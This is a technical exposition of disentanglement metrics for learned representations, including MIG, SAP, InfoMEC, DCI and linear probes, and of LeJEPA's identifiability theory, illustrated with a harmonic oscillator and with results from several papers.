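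Sine and cosine are a sensible way to store an angle, since a single number would have to jump where the circle closes. For a given energy, the oscillator's position q and velocity v are the cosine and sine of its phase, apart from scale and sign. If a researcher listed energy and phase as the ground-truth variables, an encoder that returned exactly q and v would have an information gap of zero for phase, because the two codes contain the same amount of information about it. The SAP gap for phase, measured from 0 to 2π, would be about 0.5, again because of a linear trend in one of the codes.

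### Tests with known answers

In *How Not to Measure Disentanglement*, Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke argue that a score should be high for every encoder with the property it is meant to measure, and low for every encoder without it. They treat MIG and SAP as measures of whether a change in one variable changes only one code.

SAP fails both requirements. The first counterexample takes two variables spread evenly between −1 and 1 and uses their 15th powers as codes. Each variable still has its own code, but SAP is 0.32. The second counterexample uses the two variables themselves as codes and adds a third code, the sum of their 25th powers. Changing either variable now changes two codes, but the third code is nearly flat except at the ends of the range, so a straight line fits it poorly. The reported SAP is 0.98. The formulas actually give about 0.90, which is still high enough to show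 the failure.

Sepliarskaia and colleagues find that MIG meets both requirements, with two qualifications. Their proof is for the exact mutual information, not an estimate of it. They also note that any encoder with a single code has the property, because the property does not require separate codes.

Carbonneau and colleagues studied estimates. They skipped training and wrote down encoders whose faults they could adjust, usually with 20,000 samples and ten bins. In one experiment, eight variables spread evenly between 0 and 1 each had their own code, to which they added noise:

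ẑ = (1 − α)z + αn,

where n has the same distribution as z. Scores based on information fell quickly, because even a little noise pushes codes into neighbouring bins. We can check the size of the effect at α = 0.2. The R² is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94, and so is SAP. The mutual information is 1.51 nats out of an entropy of 2.30, so MIG cannot exceed 0.66. A MIG of 0.6 may therefore describe an encoder that separates the variables perfectly and stores them with slight noise.

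Another experiment passed each variable through an increasingly steep tangent curve. SAP fell as the relation became less linear, and MIG fell because of the binning, which put about 97% of the samples into the two middle bins of ten at the steepest setting. In a third experiment, each code became a blend of two variables, with weights 1 − α and α. Both scores fell to zero when the weights were equal, as they would if every code blended all the variables.

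### Whether the scores agree

On trained networks, the scores agree better than these examples suggest. Locatello and colleagues ranked their models by six scores. All except Modularity correlated strongly with one another on dSprites, a data set of simple 2D shapes, and on two variants of it, but only mildly on other data sets. MIG agreed most closely with the disentanglement part of DCI, a score based on a probe's feature importances. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019), an earlier version of the paper by Sepliarskaia and colleagues, also found strong rank correlations on dSprites and on a set of car images.

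Carbonneau and colleagues suggest a reason. If there are as many codes as variables and the encoder represents every variable, then codes that each hold one variable also leave each variable in one code. With spare codes, several codes can hold the same variable even though each code holds only one.

Two scores can correlate over many models and still rank different models first. Carbonneau and colleagues trained a β-VAE, a VAE with an adjustable penalty on its codes, in 36 configurations on two image data sets. The top-ranked model depended on the score, and some pairs of scores ranked the models in partly opposite orders. In an earlier study, Chen and colleagues trained 200 β-VAEs and compared MIG with an older score, the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts from differences between codes which variable the experimenter held fixed. One model ranked above 75% of the others on the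 older score but above only 26% on MIG. In that model, the codes mixed the two position variables, and two codes tracked rotation in opposite directions. The classifier could still identify the fixed variable because it can combine codes.

### InfoMEC: separating the two questions

Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, replace the single gap with three scores, called InfoMEC. They start from the same normalised information as MIG, NMI_ij = I(z_i; ẑ_j)/H(z_i), and arrange it in a table with a row for each variable and a column for each code. Modularity, the property that each code holds only one variable, is

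InfoM = [(1/m) Σ_j (max_i NMI_ij / Σ_i NMI_ij) − 1/d] / (1 − 1/d).

For each code, the ratio gives the share of its information that concerns its main variable. The average share is at least 1/d, so the rest of the formula rescales it to run from 0 to 1. InfoC applies the same calculation to rows instead of columns to measure compactness, the extent to which each variable is encoded in a single code. InfoE measures explicitness. For continuous variables, it is the average R² of linear regressions that predict each variable from all the codes together.

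InfoM and InfoC are ratios, so they use every entry rather than only the top two. Storing each of four angles twice gives an InfoC of 0.43, and storing each of two angles four times gives 0.14. MIG gave 0 for both. The single code that held position and velocity gets an InfoM of 0 because its information is split evenly between them. Hsu and colleagues leave out codes that hardly vary, such as the constant one. For the rotated encoder, the main variable's share is 0.69/(0.69 + 0.14) = 0.83, so InfoM is 0.66. The entropy cancels in this ratio, which removes most of the dependence on how finely we bin position.

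Hsu and colleagues avoid binning the codes by estimating mutual information from the distances between each sample and its nearest neighbours. On three trained models, changing the binning strategy altered InfoM and InfoC drastically, while changing the number of neighbours barely affected them. The ground-truth variables must still be discrete, as they are in all four of the study's image data sets, so position and velocity would need bins.

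Scoring modularity and compactness separately can also reverse a ranking. On Shapes3D, a set of rendered scenes, the method that Chen and colleagues introduced with MIG had an InfoM (modularity) of 0.61 and an InfoC (compactness) of 0.62, while the method of Hsu and colleagues had 0.95 and 0.55. A score for compactness alone, such as MIG, would tend to favour the first model, whose codes mix more variables. The networks in this comparison had twice as many codes as variables. If all the codes are in use, at least one variable must be spread across several, so no network can score perfectly on both measures. Hsu and colleagues prioritise modularity, and *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024), which adopts their scores, does the same.

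InfoM has to be read alongside InfoE. For the noise encoder, all the mutual informations are zero, so the ratio is zero divided by zero. In a finite sample, it is a ratio of estimation errors and could take almost any value. Carbonneau and colleagues found that the older Modularity score, which also divides by the largest mutual information, gave noise too high a score for this reason.

### Two ways to a low gap

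A gap can be small because several codes share a variable, or because no code carries information about it. Vu and colleagues studied the second case in β-VAEs, whose training minimises

reconstruction error + β × penalty,

where the penalty grows as the distribution of the codes for each observation departs from a fixed standard normal distribution. Experimenters raise β to make the codes independent. MIG and SAP typically improve at first, then fall.

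A short calculation shows why they can fall. Let I be the mutual information between observations and codes. Knowing the codes can reduce the reconstruction error by at most I, from the entropy H(x) of the observations to H(x) − I. The penalty is at least I. The total is therefore at least

H(x) − I + βI = H(x) + (β − 1)I.

If β is above 1, each nat of information in the codes adds more to the loss than it removes. The loss is then lowest at I = 0, provided that the decoder, the part of the network that rebuilds the observation, can reproduce the distribution of observations without any codes.

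Vu and colleagues analyse a linear model with normal variables, whose decoder can do this by learning the right noise. They prove that for any β above 1, repeatedly solving the equations for an optimum shrinks the encoder's weights exponentially towards zero, and that MIG and SAP also go to zero. In simulations with five variables and ten codes, SAP collapsed as soon as β passed 1, whether they iterated these equations or trained the model by gradient descent.

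In deep networks trained on three image data sets, both scores peaked at intermediate values of β and declined more gradually. One likely reason is that the decoder treats pixels as independent given the codes. It can't produce a coherent image without information from the codes, so until β is large, keeping some of that information reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the β-weighted penalty. When Vu and colleagues added a further penalty on reconstruction error to models with a high β and continued training, the reconstructions improved and the gap scores generally recovered. This suggests that the low scores came largely from lost information rather than from mixing.

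The two terms of the gap are more informative than their difference. The SAP gap is zero in three different cases, but the terms are 1 and 1 when an encoder stores a variable twice, 0.5 and 0.5 for a 45-degree rotation, and 0 and 0 after a collapse. Two low terms don't prove that the information is gone, since the twisted encoder keeps all of it and its terms are 0.03 and 0.01.

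## DCI: reading disentanglement from a probe's feature importances

MIG and SAP examine the codes one at a time, so they miss information that is present only in combinations of codes. Other scores use a probe, a regression model that predicts a ground-truth variable from all the codes together, and measure how much the probe relies on each code. *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) proposed three probe-based scores, now known as DCI. Disentanglement (D) is high when each code matters for predicting only one variable, and completeness (C) is high when the probe relies on only one code to predict each variable. Informativeness (I) measures how well the probe predicts the variables.

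### Computing the scores

Take the rotated encoder of the oscillator and a linear probe. We first scale all codes and variables to mean zero and variance one, so that the weights don't depend on units, and then fit one probe per variable. With unlimited data, the probes simply undo the rotation:

q = 0.87 ẑ₁ + 0.50 ẑ₂,
v = −0.50 ẑ₁ + 0.87 ẑ₂.

Eastwood and Williams use the absolute value of each weight as the importance of that code for that variable. These importances form a matrix R, with a row for each code and a column for each variable. Dividing each column by its sum, here 1.37, gives the following shares.

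| | Position | Velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Code 1 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Code 2 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Each column is now a probability distribution over the codes. The completeness of variable j is one minus the entropy of its column,

C_j = 1 + Σ_i R_ij log_m R_ij,

and C is the average over the variables. The base of the logarithm is the number of codes, m, so C_j is 1 if the probe uses a single code and 0 if it uses all of them equally.

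For disentanglement, we divide each row by its sum to get P_ij, the distribution of a code's importance over the d variables, and compute

D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_d P_ij.

The overall score is D = Σ_i ρ_i D_i, where ρ_i is code i's share of the total importance. A code that no probe uses has a weight of zero, so it doesn't affect D.

For the rotated encoder, every row and column contains the shares 0.63 and 0.37. Their entropy is 0.95 bits out of a possible 1, so D and C are both about 0.05.

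Eastwood and Williams reported informativeness as the prediction error, so lower values were better. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the error from 1. With standardised variables and squared error, this gives R², which is 1 here.

D also detects entanglement that MIG misses when a single code stores position and velocity as the two digits of a number. A decision tree uses only that code to predict both variables, so C is 1 but D is 0.

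### Three numbers for one encoder

The rotated encoder now has an MCC of 0.87, a linear R² of 1 and a D of 0.05. The R² of 1 means that the encoder recovers the variables up to an affine map. The mixing lowers the MCC only mildly. D is low because it measures how unevenly each code's importance is divided between the variables, and a split of 63 to 37 is close to even.

Slight mixing also lowers D much more than the MCC, because the entropy of a two-way split rises steeply from zero. A rotation of 1 degree leaves the MCC above 0.999 but lowers D to 0.87. At 10 degrees, the MCC is 0.98 and D is 0.39.

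Part of this severity comes from using absolute weights. If the codes are uncorrelated, the square of a standardised weight is the share of the variable's variance that the code explains. Squaring 0.87 and 0.50 gives shares of 0.75 and 0.25, an entropy of 0.81 bits and a D of 0.19. For the 10-degree rotation, squaring raises D from 0.39 to 0.80. Two papers could therefore report very different values of D for the same codes and fitted probe.

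Eastwood and Williams acknowledge that if the data determine the variables only up to a rotation, D and C are no longer valid because they depend on an arbitrary angle, although informativeness is still valid. This applies to the oscillator, where D with absolute weights averages 0.22 over all angles.

### Why D and C need informativeness

Here are the five encoders' scores, computed with a linear probe and absolute weights. D and C are equal for each encoder with a recovery map.

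| Encoder | D and C | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled | 1 | 1 |
| Cubed | 1 | 0.60 |
| Rotated | 0.05 | 1 |
| Twisted | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Noise | about 0.2 on average | 0 |

The noise encoder scores higher than the rotated one on D and C. With unlimited data, its shares would be zero divided by zero, as with InfoM. In a finite sample, least squares produces small random weights, and dividing them by the column sum removes their scale. The pair of weights for each variable points in a random direction, as it would for a random rotation, so C again averages 0.22. Only the R² shows that these shares are meaningless.

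The penalty in the probe can cause a similar problem. Eastwood and Williams used the lasso, a linear regression that penalises the sum of the absolute weights. With standardised, uncorrelated codes, the lasso shrinks every weight towards zero by the same amount, and weights smaller than that amount become exactly zero. Shrinking the rotated encoder's weights by 0.5 leaves 0.37 and 0. D then jumps from 0.05 to 1 even though the encoder is as mixed as before, while R² drops to 0.5. Eastwood and Williams avoided this by choosing the penalty that gave the lowest error on separate data.

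Perfect D and C scores are correct for the cubed encoder, because each variable has its own code. The curvature lowers only the R².

### How the probe changes the class

Eastwood and Williams also used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. A tree splits the data at thresholds, such as "code 1 above 0.4", so it depends only on the order of a code's values. Cubing a code changes the thresholds but not the groups they create, so a forest with enough data gives the cubed encoder perfect informativeness too. Perfect scores with trees mean recovery up to the order of the variables and a monotone function of each one, rather than up to order, scale and shift as with a lasso.

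The difference was large in practice. Eastwood and Williams rendered 200,000 images of a teapot from five variables (two viewing angles and three colour values) and trained four models with ten codes each. The models were a VAE, a β-VAE, principal component analysis (PCA), which is purely linear, and InfoGAN, an image generator trained to keep its codes recoverable from its images. In the table, an error of 1 is equivalent to always guessing the mean.

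| Model | D, lasso | D, forest | Error, lasso | Error, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

InfoGAN appears to be the most informative model by a wide margin with the lasso, but the VAE has the lowest error with the forest. Much of the VAE's improvement came from the horizontal viewing angle, where the error fell from 0.61 to 0.14. The models tended to spread this angle over several codes as curved functions, from which a linear probe can't recover it.

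Changing the probe also changes the importance measure. Eastwood and Williams counted how many cases the forest split on each code, while many later implementations add up how much each code's splits reduce the prediction error. In the rotated encoder, the codes are independent and the variable is a sum of one term from each, so a split on one code reduces only the variance due to that code. A fully grown tree therefore gives the two codes shares of 0.75 and 0.25 under the second measure, and D is 0.19, as with squared weights.

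Eastwood and colleagues tested several probes on MPI3D, a set of photographs of a robot arm with seven known variables, and included the raw pixels as a code for comparison. With a random forest as the probe, the pixels had a D of 0.84, which would pass for a success in most papers, while a β-VAE had 0.39. With a small neural network, the pixels had 0.22 and the β-VAE 0.46. The pixels may have scored so well with the random forest because trees can pick out a few pixels that depend on a single variable, such as the background colour.

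The appropriate probe depends on which model will later use the codes. Eastwood and colleagues trained 30 autoencoders and measured how well simple models could solve 14 further tasks from their codes. When both the probes and the later models were forests, D had a correlation of 0.80 with performance. When the probes were neural networks and the later models were linear, the correlation was 0.15. A linear model can undo a rotation without added complexity, but a tree splits on one code at a time and needs many splits to follow a slanted boundary.

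### What perfect scores guarantee

Eastwood and colleagues prove that if there are as many codes as variables and D = C = 1, the importance matrix R is a permutation matrix, which pairs each code with one variable. Scores of 1 require zero entropy, and an entropy is zero only if the whole distribution is on one entry, so every row and every column of R has exactly one non-zero entry.

This result concerns the probe, and the authors need further conditions to reach the codes themselves:

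- If a linear probe predicts the variables perfectly and R comes from its absolute weights, each code equals one variable up to sign. Both have been standardised, so in the original units this means recovery up to order, scale and shift.
- If a nonlinear probe predicts perfectly, is invertible and differentiable, and R_ij is zero exactly when the probe for variable j doesn't depend on code i, each code is an invertible function of one variable.

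The condition on R_ij excludes some common importance measures. For neural networks, Eastwood and colleagues used SAGE, which averages how much each code contributes to predictive performance. A code that helps on some inputs and hurts on others can have zero importance even though the probe uses it. The usual importances of a random forest meet the condition, but a forest's predictions change in steps, so it is neither invertible nor differentiable. None of the nonlinear probes in their experiments is therefore guaranteed to meet all the theorem's conditions.

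*DCI-ES* adds a score called explicitness (E), which is 1 when the simplest probe in a series predicts as well as the more complex ones. If that simplest probe is linear, I = E = 1 means the encoder recovers the variables up to an invertible linear map, whatever D and C are. The rotated encoder is an example. If all four scores are 1, the encoder recovers the variables up to order and sign after standardisation.

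All these guarantees require exact values. They give no bound on how far the codes can be from the variables when D is 0.9. The meaning of a D of 0.9 also depends on whether the probe is a lasso, a random forest or a neural network.

### Entangled codes with high scores

Mahon, Sha and Lukasiewicz (2024), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, argue that common scores, including DCI, can rate entangled codes highly. In one of their examples, a two-valued variable has its own code but also equals 1 exactly when two other codes differ. Neither of those two codes alone gives any information about the variable, so scores that compare codes and variables pair by pair don't detect the dependence, and neither does a linear probe. A nonlinear probe could use the two codes together, but it gains nothing from doing so while the variable's own code is available, so its importances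 may not reflect the dependence either. Zhang, Le Blouch and colleagues (2023), in *An extension of disentanglement metrics and its application to voice*, also conclude that DCI and MIG can overstate disentanglement, after recovering a variable from a representation that they had altered.

Mahon and colleagues also object that most scores let the same code represent several variables. In their example, the images show blue or yellow squares and circles. The first code is 0 for blue squares, 1 for yellow circles and random otherwise, so it predicts both colour and shape with 75% accuracy. The second code is noise. Replacing the noise with a code that predicts shape with 70% accuracy brings the representation closer to one code per variable, but Mahon and colleagues calculate that this lowers MIG, SAP and DCI.

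For DCI, the objection applies to completeness (C) rather than disentanglement (D). If we set importance proportional to mutual information, C falls from 1 to about 0.52, but D rises from 0 to about 0.23. Reporting the component scores separately avoids much of the problem.

Mahon and colleagues propose two replacements. Both begin by assigning a different code to each variable, using the Hungarian algorithm to maximise the total mutual information. Single-neuron classification (SNC) is the accuracy a with which the assigned code alone identifies the variable's value, corrected for the accuracy r expected by chance:

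SNC = max(0, (a − r)/(1 − r)).

Neuron knockout (NK) trains one neural network to predict the variable from all the codes and another to predict it from all except the one assigned to it. The score is the difference between their accuracies. On Shapes3D, a β-VAE had an SNC of only 20%, although a network using all its codes was almost perfectly accurate. Removing the assigned code lowered accuracy by only 8 percentage points, so the other codes also contained most of the information.

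However, a high NK doesn't mean that the assigned code is sufficient. We can see this by scoring the oscillator's encoders with R² instead of accuracy. For the rotated encoder, removing the assigned code lowers R² from 1 to 0.25, a loss of 0.75. For the twisted encoder, the best nonlinear prediction from the remaining code reaches only 0.20, a loss of 0.80. Knockout ranks the twisted encoder higher because recovering either variable requires both of its codes. The single-code score corrects this ranking, since the assigned codes alone reach an R² of 0.75 for the rotated encoder and 0.25 for the twisted one.

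To test their scores, Mahon and colleagues withheld some combinations of shape and size during training and checked whether a classifier could recognise them from the codes. Across six models and three image data sets, accuracy correlated at 0.85 with SNC, 0.72 with NK, 0.57 with MIG and 0.49 with DCI. This is weaker support for SNC than it appears, because on two of the data sets accuracy was close to chance for every model, which left little to predict. On Shapes3D, the only data set where models clearly differed, the correlation was again 0.85 for SNC, but it was 0.82 for completeness alone.

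### Scores and steering in language models

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied the extended scores to two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar that set each sentence's voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain. They trained sparse autoencoders on the models' internal activations. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are meant to be zero for any one input. The features serve as the codes, and the four sentence properties are the ground-truth variables. Mueller and colleagues also varied how often positive sentiment and the science domain occurred together.

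Every type of autoencoder had high D, I and E but low C. Most features responded to one property, but each property was spread over many features. Probes allowed only a limited number of features generally stopped improving at about ten. Mueller and colleagues interpret the high I and E as recovery up to a linear map. Since there are far more features than properties, these scores show only that weighted sums of features can predict the properties, not that the properties determine the features.

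They then tested what the features do. For each property value, such as past tense, they found the most strongly correlated feature and set it to five times its highest training activation. They used a probe on the model's last layer to measure the change in every value's log-odds. A feature's selectivity is the change in its target value's log-odds divided by the sum of the changes for all values of the other three properties.

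Given the high D, Mueller and colleagues expected high selectivity, and they expected steering to fail only when the target barely moved. Instead the targets moved as intended, but so did many unrelated properties. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25, for one autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, to 0.84, for another on Pythia-70M. The denominator adds up seven to nine other values, so a selectivity of 0.25 means that a typical unrelated value moved about half as much as the target, and 0.84 means about 15% as much. The most selective features scored above 1, so some properties could be steered with fairly little effect on the others.

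When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the result almost exactly matched the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98, so interactions between features don't explain the side effects. The choice of features doesn't seem to explain them either, because selecting features by their estimated effect on the last-layer probe, instead of by correlation, gave slightly lower selectivity.

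A more likely explanation is that D measures what a feature reveals about the input, while steering depends on how later layers use the feature. A feature can respond only to tense and still feed into computations that affect sentiment. The size of the intervention may also have contributed, since five times the training maximum is far outside the range of activations used to compute D.

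## Linear probes: recovery up to an affine map

Researchers often report the informativeness part of DCI alone, as the R² of a linear probe. It is the usual test of affine recovery.

### What a perfect score implies

A linear probe for the variable z_i is a weighted sum of all the codes plus a constant:

z_i ≈ w_i1 ẑ₁ + … + w_im ẑ_m + c_i.

We choose the weights and the constant to minimise the squared error on a training sample. On a separate, held-out sample we then compute

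R² = 1 − Σ(z_i − prediction)² / Σ(z_i − mean)²,

and average over the variables. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than guessing the mean. Held-out scores can also be negative, because a badly fitted probe can do worse than the mean. As with the weak MCC, the separate sample matters most when there are many codes.

Suppose that R² is 1 for every variable and that there are as many codes as variables. Then z = Wẑ + c for some square matrix W. If W had no inverse, some weighted sum of its rows would be zero, and the same weighted sum of the variables would be constant. This happens only if the variables are redundant, for example if the list includes one temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. (One code could then hold the temperature and the other could hold anything at all.) If no such weighted sum is constant, W has an inverse and

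ẑ = W⁻¹(z − c),

so the recovery map is affine and invertible. Nonlinear dependence between the variables does not spoil the argument. In an electrical circuit that Joshi and colleagues use as an example, voltage is the product of current and resistance, but no weighted sum of the three is constant.

Rotating or rescaling the codes ẑ doesn't change a linear probe's score. More generally, if we replace ẑ by Aẑ + b, with A invertible, a probe can make the same predictions with different weights and a different intercept. The R² for velocity can therefore be 1 even if no single code represents velocity.

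### Predicting the codes from the variables

We can also run the regression the other way and predict each code from the variables. Here are both scores for the oscillator.

| Encoder | R², variables from codes | R², codes from variables |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated | 1 | 1 |
| Cubed | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Twisted | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Noise | 0 | 0 |

The first column is the R² of the linear probe that we used for DCI. The two columns agree because there are as many codes as variables, and neither the codes nor the variables are correlated among themselves, so each score is the average of the same squared correlations. The scores can differ when the number of codes m exceeds the number of variables d. For example, if an encoder returns position q, velocity v and the energy q² + v², a linear probe recovers both variables perfectly, so the first score is 1. But the energy has no linear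 correlation with position or velocity, so the second score is only 2/3. It would also be 2/3 if the third code were random noise. When m exceeds d, only the second score shows whether the codes contain anything besides affine functions of the variables.

The second score isn't enough by itself either, because an encoder that outputs three copies of q gets a perfect 1 even though it has lost velocity completely.

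### Networks that agree up to a linear map

One reason to expect a network to store variables linearly comes from theorems showing that the training problem determines the variables up to a linear map. Linear probes take little compute and are easy to interpret, but those advantages are no reason to expect linear storage.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved an early theorem of this kind. It covers models that choose an answer y, given an input x, with probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). In the language model GPT-2, x is the text so far, f(x) is the last hidden layer, and g(y) is a learned vector for each possible next token. For any two answers a and b,

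(g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = log p(a|x) − log p(b|x).

If two networks give the same probabilities, the right-hand side is the same for both. Now take m pairs of answers whose difference vectors g(a) − g(b) are linearly independent in each network. This gives m linear equations,

L₁ᵀ f₁(x) = L₂ᵀ f₂(x),

where the matrices L₁ and L₂ contain the difference vectors. Both matrices are invertible, so f₁ is a linear function of f₂. A classifier needs at least m + 1 classes to supply enough pairs.

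Roeder and colleagues checked the prediction on four sizes of GPT-2, using about 2,000 sentences. After linear alignment, the last hidden layers correlated more strongly across models than three earlier layers did, which the theorem doesn't cover. In another experiment, on image patches, networks became more similar with more data or more hidden units.

The theorem compares two networks, not a network and the ground-truth variables. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) notes that identifiability theory usually makes the second comparison, and sets out to extend the result to it. Without that extension, the networks could match each other and still all have learned the twisted codes of the oscillator. One way to extend the result is to assume that the true probabilities also have the form exp(z·g(y)), up to normalisation, with the true variables z in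 place of f(x). The same proof, applied to a network and the true distribution, then shows that the network recovers z up to a linear map. This assumes much more than that the data depend on z.

### LeJEPA and the cost of nonlinearity

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) compares the codes directly with the true variables. LeJEPA is a method for training an encoder on pairs of related observations, or views, such as nearby video frames. An alignment term in its loss penalises differences between the two views' codes. An encoder could minimise this term by giving every observation the same codes, so a second term pushes the distribution of the codes towards independent standard normals.

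The main theorem assumes that the true variables are independent standard normals, and that each changes between views according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh standard normal noise. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between successive values, and it is the same for every variable. The function g that produces the observations may be highly nonlinear, provided that the encoder can undo it. There are as many codes as variables, and the codes meet the normality constraint exactly. The encoder minimises

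L = E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖² = 2d − 2 Σ_i E[h_i(z′) h_i(z)].

The second form holds because every code has a variance of 1. Minimising the loss therefore maximises each code's correlation with itself across the two views.

To find the largest possible correlation, Klindt and colleagues write each code as a sum of Hermite polynomials. For one variable, the first three are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. Under a standard normal distribution, they are uncorrelated with one another. The transition from one view to the next shrinks each of them by a power of ρ. The quadratic case takes one line to check:

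E[z′² − 1 | z] = ρ²z² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(z² − 1).

In general, a polynomial of degree k keeps a correlation of ρᵏ. With several variables, the degrees add, so the product qv has degree 2. If w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on are the shares of a code's variance at each degree, its correlation across views is

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ.

Because the shares sum to 1 and ρ², ρ³ and the rest are all smaller than ρ, the correlation reaches ρ only if w₁ = 1, which means the code is linear. The codes must also be uncorrelated with a variance of 1, so the matrix Q that produces them must be orthogonal. The theorem gives a minimum loss of 2(1 − ρ)d, which an encoder reaches exactly when h(z) = Qz, a rotation or reflection of the true variables. The proof doesn't require h to be smooth or even invertible.

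The share w₁ is also the R² in the previous table for predicting codes from variables. A linear probe can predict only the degree-1 part of a code, because the higher-degree parts are uncorrelated with the variables. For example, q³ is the sum of 3q and q³ − 3q, which have variances of 9 and 6, so w₁ = 9/15 = 0.60, as before.

### Why alignment excludes the twisted encoder

The twisted encoder meets the normality constraint perfectly, as the first section showed. To see what alignment adds, we can compute the average correlation of its codes across views, which a Gaussian integral gives in closed form:

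ρ / (5 − 4ρ²)².

At ρ = 0.9 this is 0.29, while a linear code has 0.9. The two codes together have an alignment loss of 2.84, against a minimum of 0.40. The encoder does badly because, in a large swing, even a small change in energy between views turns the codes a long way. For small ρ, the formula is close to 0.04ρ, which matches the R² of 0.04.

Klindt and colleagues generate observations with a similar spiral, which rotates each point by an angle proportional to its distance from the origin. These observations are already standard normal, so an encoder that returned them unchanged would satisfy the constraint without recovering the variables. Encoders trained with both terms undid the spiral up to a rotation.

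The theorem doesn't apply to a real undisturbed oscillator, however, because it requires each variable to change independently of the others, and the oscillator's next position depends on its present velocity. The oscillator's energy is constant, so a code that depends only on energy has a correlation of 1 across views. Alignment would favour that code over both position and velocity. To meet the theorem's assumptions, a researcher would have to create the second view by adding the right kind of noise to each variable separately.

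### Why the variables have to be normal

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse for all worlds in which the variables are independent, keep the same distribution over time, and change by a function of their current value plus independent noise. They relax the constraint on the codes, which need only be uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. If every optimal encoder under this constraint is linear, the variables must be normally distributed.

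The proof treats time as continuous and looks for the function φ of a variable that changes most slowly. If p is the variable's density, K the strength of the noise and λ the rate at which φ loses its correlation, then

K(pφ′)′ = −λpφ.

For linear recovery, the slowest function has to be the variable itself, so we can set φ = z for a variable with mean zero. The equation becomes Kp′ = −λpz, and its solution is a normal density proportional to exp(−λz²/2K).

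For other distributions, the slowest function is still monotone but nonlinear, so a linear probe can score below 1 even though training has preserved the order of each variable's values.

The LeJEPA theorem is compatible with the failure of linear ICA when two or more variables are normal, because ICA is meant to separate the variables and the theorem leaves the rotation undetermined.

Even normal variables must change at similar rates. Suppose a slow variable has a correlation of 0.99 across views and a fast one has 0.9. The square of the slow variable, after subtracting its mean, has a correlation of 0.99² ≈ 0.98. An encoder with two uncorrelated codes therefore aligns the views better by storing the slow variable and its square than by storing both variables. Klindt and colleagues confirmed in an experiment that the square of the slow variable displaced the fast one.

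### How close is close enough?

No trained network reaches the optimum exactly, so the useful question is how much error a near-optimal loss allows. Let δ be the amount by which the alignment loss exceeds the value for a linear encoder with the same total variance. Let ε measure how far the covariance matrix of the codes is from the identity. With D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)), some orthogonal Q satisfies

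E‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)².

The denominator is the loss added by moving one unit of variance from degree 1 to degree 2, the kind of nonlinearity that adds the least loss. For two variables with ρ = 0.95, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0, the squared error is at most 0.12 out of a total variance of 2. At ρ = 0.99, the same excess loss gives a bound of 0.76. When the views are nearly identical, almost any smooth code correlates well across them, so alignment is a weaker test.

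For a fixed δ, the bound is tightest near ρ = 0.5, but in a search over 63 training settings, the best results, with an R² above 0.97, came at ρ between 0.9 and 0.95. Presumably the trained networks had a smaller excess loss when the views were more alike.

The largest experiment used between 2 and 4,096 normally distributed variables. Up to 2,048 variables, linear probes on the codes had an R² above 0.999. Probes on the raw observations already scored between 0.73 and 0.78, so a score of 0.75 would have been no evidence of learning. With 64 or more variables, InfoNCE, a common alternative objective, scored between 0.57 and 0.73, always below the raw observations. Klindt and colleagues attribute InfoNCE's lower scores to a setting they kept fixed as the number of variables grew.

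At 4,096 variables, LeJEPA's score also dropped, to 0.66, when each training step used 256 examples. With 1,024 examples per step, it was 0.9994. Klindt and colleagues note that 256 examples are too few to estimate the full covariance of 4,096 codes. That can't be the whole explanation, because LeJEPA worked with 256 examples per step at 2,048 codes. The encoders' architecture was designed to invert the generating function, so this experiment tests the training objective more than the ability of ordinary networks to undo an unknown g.

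R² can't distinguish a rotation from any other invertible linear map, so Klindt and colleagues separately measured how far the fitted matrix was from orthogonal. This error rose from about 0.00001 with two variables to 0.02 with 2,048. Orthogonality matters for planning because rotations preserve distances. The plan that ends closest to a goal in the codes then also ends closest to it in the true variables. This isn't guaranteed under a shear, which changes distances but still gives an R² of 1.

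They then trained encoders on images of a simulated robot arm with two joint angles. When the angles followed the assumed normal process, R² rose from 0.67 at ρ = 0.3 to 0.95 at ρ = 0.9 and above, and was the same in both probe directions. With frames from a trained controller, the results depended on the time between views and the probe's direction.

| Frames between views | First angle from codes | Second angle from codes | Codes from angles |
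|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.03 | −0.39 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.44 |

Klindt and colleagues' statement that the total R² never exceeds 0.5 in this condition is true only of predicting the codes from the variables. When the variables are predicted from the codes, which is the direction most papers report, the average reaches 0.79. The controller's movements also violated several assumptions at once, since the two angles changed at different rates and wrapped around at a full turn. A cleaner test of the converse varied only the shape of the variables' distribution, from heavy-tailed to nearly uniform, and R² peaked at the normal distribution, as predicted.

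### Linear in which variables?

A linear score also depends on how we write down the ground truth. An encoder that returns exactly the position q and velocity v has an R² of 1 for both, but 0 for energy, even though energy is a simple function of q and v.

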